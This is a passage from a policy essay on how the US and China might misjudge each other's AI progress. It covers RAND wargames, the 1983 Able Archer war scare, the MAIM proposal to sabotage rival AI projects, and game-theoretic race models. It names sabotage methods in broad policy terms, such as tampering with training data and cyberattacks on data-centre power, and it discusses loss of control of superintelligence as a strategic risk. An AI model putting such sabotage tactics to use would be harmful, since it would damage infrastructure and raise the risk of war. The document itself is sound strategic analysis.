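Finally, the formula leaves out the law. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, and few international lawyers would extend that right to an advantage a rival might gain.

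### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which a state might attack over AGI and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. The finding is a reasoned judgment about how leaders would behave, and neither abstract gives a number for "low".

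The study identifies four main variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*. Three correspond to parts of the formula: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work and what it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A leader who saw an even chance of incurring the same cost of 120 later anyway would count only half of it as extra, and the threshold would fall from 24 per cent to 12. The second-hand report would then be enough to meet the threshold again, though nobody had learned anything more about AI.

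According to the RAND study, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that the better advisers persuade government leaders that AI is immensely powerful, the more tempting an attack may look.

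Rendall and colleagues similarly think preventive war may be less likely because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this also leads policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Ignorance seems a poor safeguard against war, because a leader who first takes AGI seriously when reading an alarming intelligence report will have little time to learn why the report might be wrong.

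Burdette and Demelash also found that states were more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would already know how useful it was, and could use it to make an attack more effective. The most dangerous false report might therefore be one that leads the state ahead in the race to overestimate how fast its rival is catching up.

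Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to expect restraint. They doubt that either nuclear power would go to war over an activity that looks harmless, and think that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

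*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes a debate over whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. In her chapter, "Racing toward clarity," Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable. Speed might shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead, but it would also leave governments less time to check each report.

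The RAND study recommends making attacks less attractive by developing AI in dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. RAND has since proposed an "AGI Rideout" strategy that relies partly on such resilience. If these measures cut an attack's chance of success from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the threshold with C at 20 and L at 1,000 would rise from 4 per cent to 20 per cent. But small, hardened sites are also harder to monitor. A rival could mistake protection for concealment, and inspectors would have many more places to visit.

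### Two Moonshots

RAND has run exercises to test how officials might respond to a report of this kind. By the time Rich Girven described the series, its staff had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. They ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times, with players acting as the president's national security advisers.

In the first turn, the players had to assess an American intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they had to assess a leading American company's claim that its system had crossed the threshold to AGI, and its request for government support on that basis.

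In Girven's summary, China announces the programme. Whether the decision was announced or secret would matter in a real crisis, because China could announce a programme as a bluff, while a secret decision would be better evidence of what its leaders wanted. Neither would show that the 12-month deadline was realistic. A government that treated the deadline as a forecast would make the mistake Qian describes of confusing Chinese ambitions with achievements.

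In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that the players wanted to know whether the technical claims were true. The players also asked what was holding AI companies back, and many favoured more investment, looser energy rules or access to government data. Above all, they wanted a quick way to assess whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage, and exactly how the United States would be worse off if China reached it first.

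Players who expected a large advantage for whoever came first wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. How much time players thought they had depended on what they meant by "AGI", so disagreement over the definition led to disagreement over how quickly to act.

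The players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

As in the threshold calculation, players given the same intelligence favoured different responses depending on what they thought was at stake. The exercise can't show how many real officials would take each side, and Predd and colleagues don't say in their summary how many players did.

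Governments could settle some of these questions before a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends plans as detailed as the nuclear war plan that the United States maintained from 1961 to 2003. One would cover how to respond to compelling evidence that China had AGI or was about to get it. Another would cover how to respond if a nuclear-armed state threatened to attack the American project. The first plan would be most useful if it defined "compelling" before anyone had a stake in whether a particular report qualified.

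### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

Beijing could also be wrong about Washington. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to track American AI well, and argues that Chinese beliefs about the consequences of American superintelligence will therefore be closely related to the truth. But the Soviet Union had excellent spies in the early 1980s, and its leaders still wrongly feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

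In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of these preparations. They called it Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Most of what the West knows about the operation's early years comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British.

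Moscow told its officers in London to watch for lights on late at government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars and changes at blood donation centres. Gordievsky later wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for alarming information, so they supplied it. Their reports worried Moscow, which then asked for more.

A later list of the operation's indicators, preserved in East German files, had 292 entries. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in an ordinary peacetime week. Officers would then see about 15 warning signs a week. If real preparations would set off half the list, seeing only 15 would be strong evidence that no attack was coming. But a headquarters that heard about those 15, and not about the 277 that looked normal, could easily conclude that an attack was coming.

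An agency looking for a rival's secret AGI project could make the same mistake when researchers stop publishing or data centres suddenly use more power. To avoid this, it would need its officers to report ordinary weeks as well as unusual ones.

The KGB also used a computer model that scored Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode for the White House in 1990, reported that Soviet experts considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerous. In 1984 the score was 45. Soviet leaders were therefore getting regular reports that their country was in decline, which is when a preventive attack is most tempting, according to Fearon's theory.

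In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Moscow sent its officers abroad an urgent message reporting an alert at American bases, though no such alert had taken place. As one possible explanation, Moscow suggested that a countdown to a nuclear attack had begun under cover of the exercise. Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

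An exercise of this kind is meant to look like preparation for war, so observing one is weak evidence of whether an attack is coming. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, was a better source, and later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing an attack. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If NATO forces had gone on alert, Moscow would have seen a real warning sign as well as the false ones.

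Historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board rejected that conclusion six years later and wrote that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who helped get many of the American records released, also thinks the danger was serious. Simon Miles disagrees in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), which draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc. He argues that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that Operation RYAN was still under construction in 1983.

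Miles is more convincing about the Soviet leaders, because nobody has produced good evidence that they came close to ordering an attack. The aircraft alerts are harder to dismiss, and a nervous commander can start a war that his leaders don't want. Even by Miles's account, the Soviet Union had set up a system that rewarded officers for reporting signs of an attack that nobody was planning.

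## Deterrence by threat of sabotage when progress is hard to observe

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing watch each other's AI projects as closely as the KGB watched for signs of a nuclear attack, and be ready to sabotage any that become too threatening. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it could keep the peace, but only if each government can tell roughly what the other is doing.

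### The threat and the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system or destroy them if it lost control. Other states' survival is at risk either way, so they would rather disable the project than wait. If every government understands this, none should rush to build superintelligence, because its rivals would stop it.

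The sabotage would escalate in steps. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might covertly disrupt a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. The order matters because it gives the rival a chance to back down after a cyberattack, before it is bombed.

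Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that AI projects are currently easy targets because frontier training needs large, hot buildings and a fragile supply of chips, and most laboratories have poor security. To keep the arrangement stable, the original proposal would have governments explain their escalation ladders, build data centres in remote places and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, ideally with inspections later.

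The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of attacking first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects to this difference. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy.

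### What each side would have to see

For MAIM to work, four things have to be visible to at least one side.

| What has to be visible | Who has to see it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's progress | The state making the threat | The best evidence is inside the laboratory |
| The point that triggers sabotage | Both states | AI takes over research gradually |
| The source and purpose of an attack | The target | Covert sabotage is meant to look like something else |
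| Whether the attack worked | The attacker | The project may recover in secret |

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the third row, arguing that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never tell who was responsible. They are right about the risk, but they also want to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that warning if it mistakes the attack for a fault. Training on thousands of chips fails often, as Meta found with Llama 3, so engineers could easily blame a spoiled run on bad hardware. Even if they suspected sabotage, they might blame the wrong country or a criminal.

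The attacker may also misjudge what it has achieved. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The article also describes two series of tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

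The threat of slowing a project may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to a state and the attempt costs 50. If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 per cent, so deterrence requires sabotage to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. If a sabotaged state also lost 200 in other ways, the attempt would need a 21 per cent chance of escape, but the saboteur would be threatening much more than an AI project. MIRI considers such broader punishment far more dangerous.

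### The observability objection

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons governments would misjudge each other's progress.

Governments that count chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, and Arnold gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example. Progress could also come in a burst that ends before a foreign intelligence service has understood it. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some have several sites. Spying can also raise tensions, because a state that steals a model's design to assess it can use the same design to catch up.

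These problems can lead a state to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares for sabotage, but the chips are for a national cloud service. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing. China could make the second error more likely by understating its progress.

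*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had made a similar objection within days of the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr saw no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubted that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They expected each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and thought the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also found the threat hard to believe, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons.

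A small error rate adds up when governments repeatedly review their intelligence. Suppose each government does so every month, and each review has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding that the rival has crossed the line. Over five years, the two governments would make 120 reviews, with a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If they required stronger evidence and cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, that chance would fall to 11 per cent, but they would also miss more real cases.

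On MAIM's escalation ladder, a false alarm would lead first to covert sabotage, which a state could later stop, rather than to bombing. But a target that discovered the sabotage would know only that somebody had attacked it, and might conclude that the attacker was racing to build advanced AI and wanted to remove a competitor.

### What MAIM's defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened governments would consider attacking even if no one had written a strategy for it, and that without agreed steps, those governments might begin with something worse. In their view, MAIM makes that response safer.

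This is a good answer to the claim that a race without MAIM would be calm, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that a declared policy of sabotage gives each side more reason to hide. Under the original proposal, the threat of attack would win a state the right to inspect its rival. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The state would instead have to threaten projects or property not clearly connected with dangerous AI, and the target might resist that as blackmail.

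The defenders' red line for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. This is much better than a line at "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call vacuous. But a laboratory could approach it by automating a little more research each month, and a foreign observer might never find one month that was clearly worse than the last. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to cutting a salami slice by slice.

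Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Oscar Delaney of IAPS, who co-wrote the salami-slicing article, lists a similar argument against his own doubts. NATO doesn't say exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that NATO never would.

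Both examples support ambiguity about the response more than ambiguity about the act that would trigger it. NATO can see the aircraft on radar, and Americans would notice a power outage. But a government threatening to respond to a recursion may not know that one has begun.

One defender, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would also make the rival's progress easier to observe, since the thief could test the model. But theft would be a poor remedy if the main danger were losing control of superintelligence, because two states would have the model instead of one.

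### How long a rival would have to notice

Much of the argument depends on how long a recursion would last. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, months to years pass between the start of automated research and superintelligence. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the gap could be days or weeks.

IAPS's Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the change took months to years. The early stages should be visible as AI takes over more of the research, and American laboratories are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. MAIM depends on a pace in that range. A much faster change could catch China unawares, while a much slower one might let China keep up by copying, and the United States might never gain the decisive advantage that would justify sabotage.

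Delaney gives two reasons why even that pace might not be enough. Progress has been fairly steady so far, but a large algorithmic breakthrough could produce a sudden jump. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might see the evidence but not believe what it implied.

The illustrative reviews show why duration matters. Suppose the stricter standard of evidence cuts the monthly chance of spotting a real recursion from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

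| Length of the recursion | Chance of spotting it, looser standard | Chance of spotting it, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 20% |
| 3 months | 88% | 49% |
| 12 months | Over 99% | 93% |

A government that expected a year's warning could demand strong evidence and so avoid most false alarms. If it expected three months, it would have to accept either frequent false alarms or an even chance of missing a real recursion. It would also need time to decide and to attack, so it would have to detect the recursion well before the end.

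Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what actually happens. These are one researcher's judgments, and he has said he wants others to examine the premises.

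Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a gloomier conclusion. He begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. Repeating the game, or adding superweapons or pre-emptive strikes, makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The equilibrium of the basic game is mutual sabotage, which is closer to what MIRI saw in the exercises than to the restraint that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

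### Whether better information makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that, in a simple model of a race, the danger can increase when each side sees the other's progress clearly. Critics and defenders of MAIM both assume that seeing clearly would make the two sides safer.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses how much safety, s, to build in, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Caution slows a team down:

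race score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The enmity e measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Take two bitter enemies, with e at 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, the model gives these results:

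| What the teams know | Safety the winner chooses | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | Complete | 0% |
| Their own capability only | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The size of its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

Teams that know neither side's capability have an even chance of winning at full safety, and cutting corners would add more risk than the better odds would justify. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When both capabilities are known, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows, because the laggard will give up all safety if that lets it win. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

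Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams learn more about themselves and each other. It can also rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially where risk-taking matters more than skill.

However, disaster is sometimes less likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. If e is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the same equations give a 78 per cent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent when each also knows its rival's. A mildly hostile team that can see it is well behind would rather let a safer leader win than overtake it recklessly.

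The model also depends on the assumption that the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. Their players are states that trade safety for performance while building a dangerous military technology, and a state that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. They call a race more "decisive" if a small lead makes a bigger difference. One standard formula for contests, with performances x and y and decisiveness d, is:

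chance that x wins = xᵈ ÷ (xᵈ + yᵈ)

With a 10 per cent lead, x has a 52 per cent chance of winning if d is 1, 72 per cent if d is 10 and 99 per cent if d is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete harder and more dangerously. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive.

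That exception is a problem for MAIM, whose advocates fear superintelligence because they think a small lead could become total dominance, which would make the race about as decisive as possible. If they are right, better mutual observation could reduce mistaken attacks but make the two laboratories more careless. Openness looks safer in the model if a small lead matters less, but then states also have less reason to threaten sabotage.

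Neither model is enough to settle what governments should do, because neither includes the possibility that a state attacks its rival's project by mistake. In a real crisis, learning that the rival's alarming new data centre serves an online shop would help a state avoid that mistake. The models are better at showing what might happen if accurate intelligence revealed that the two sides were level. Both also treat capability as one number, while governments would see a rival stronger in some areas than in others.

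In a third model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile rival may not wait until it has caught up. Telling a government that it is behind could therefore calm it or make it reckless, depending on what it thinks the leader will do with the lead.

### Strategies that need less knowledge

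MIRI would keep the threat of force but move the red line much earlier, to manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than an algorithm, though they would still miss small clusters. A government would no longer have to judge a model's capabilities or guess what they would become after further training. But such a line would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and both governments would have to want that.

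RAND's alternative, set out in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it, so Washington would not have to know exactly when a Chinese laboratory crossed some threshold. It would still need to know what new weapons to defend against, but a mistake would more often lead to wasted money than to an unprovoked attack.

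Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants more intelligence, including early reports of misuse and loss of control, and continued investment so that neither side falls decisively behind. The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps. If it does, late or mistaken intelligence matters less, because no single month decides the outcome. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change the situation, though he thinks his strategy has enough "shock absorbers" to cope.

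*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a state a selfish reason to invest in resilience. Jackson measures success in AI as the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that recovers quickly from accidents could do better than one with slightly better models. Resilience could benefit that country even if it knew nothing about its rival.

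Resilience can look like concealment, though, especially if a state hides and disperses parts of its AI industry, as Mazarr suggests. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy protection against sabotage as a sign of belligerence, especially if the state also refuses to be transparent. If Washington followed Frelinger and Mueller in protecting its data centres, while Beijing thought like Hendrycks and Khoja, Beijing could take a defensive measure as proof of a bid for dominance. Washington could reduce that risk by explaining the policy before it started building.

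Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, proposes speeding up AI development to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. In her chapter for Perry World House and RAND, she compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that once AGI exists, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so misread each other less.

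Speed alone would not produce this result. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if designs stay secret. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out. The transparency she assumes is much of what MAIM's critics think is missing.

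The false-alarm example suggests how much depends on that assumption. If faster development halved the uncertain period from five years to two and a half, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 70 per cent to 45. If rushed analysts also made mistakes twice as often, the chance would return to 70 per cent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the opposing chapter, argues that companies already neglect safety to keep up with competitors. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which would leave little time to build the shared tests and forecasting tools that Kreps has in mind.

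The strategies can be compared by what a government would need to know about its rival and what could happen if it were wrong.

| Strategy | What it must know about the rival | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM, with a red line at recursion | How far AI has taken over research inside the laboratory | Sabotage of an innocent project, or a missed breakthrough |
| Early red lines | Where chips are made and how many are in one place | Conflict over ordinary data centres, or a missed small project |
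| AGI Rideout | Which AI-enabled weapons it may face | Money spent on the wrong defences, or a gap in them |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Broad trends, and early signs of misuse or lost control | Late response to a sudden jump |
| Faster, more open development | Test results and scale of training, in good time | A closer and more reckless race |

AGI Rideout requires the least intelligence gathering, which is a strong argument for it while a rival's progress is hard to observe. It does less to address the other danger that led Hendrycks and colleagues to propose sabotage, which is that a rival's laboratory might lose control of its own system. Hardened American data centres wouldn't prevent that, and the US government would still want to know what was happening inside the Chinese laboratory.
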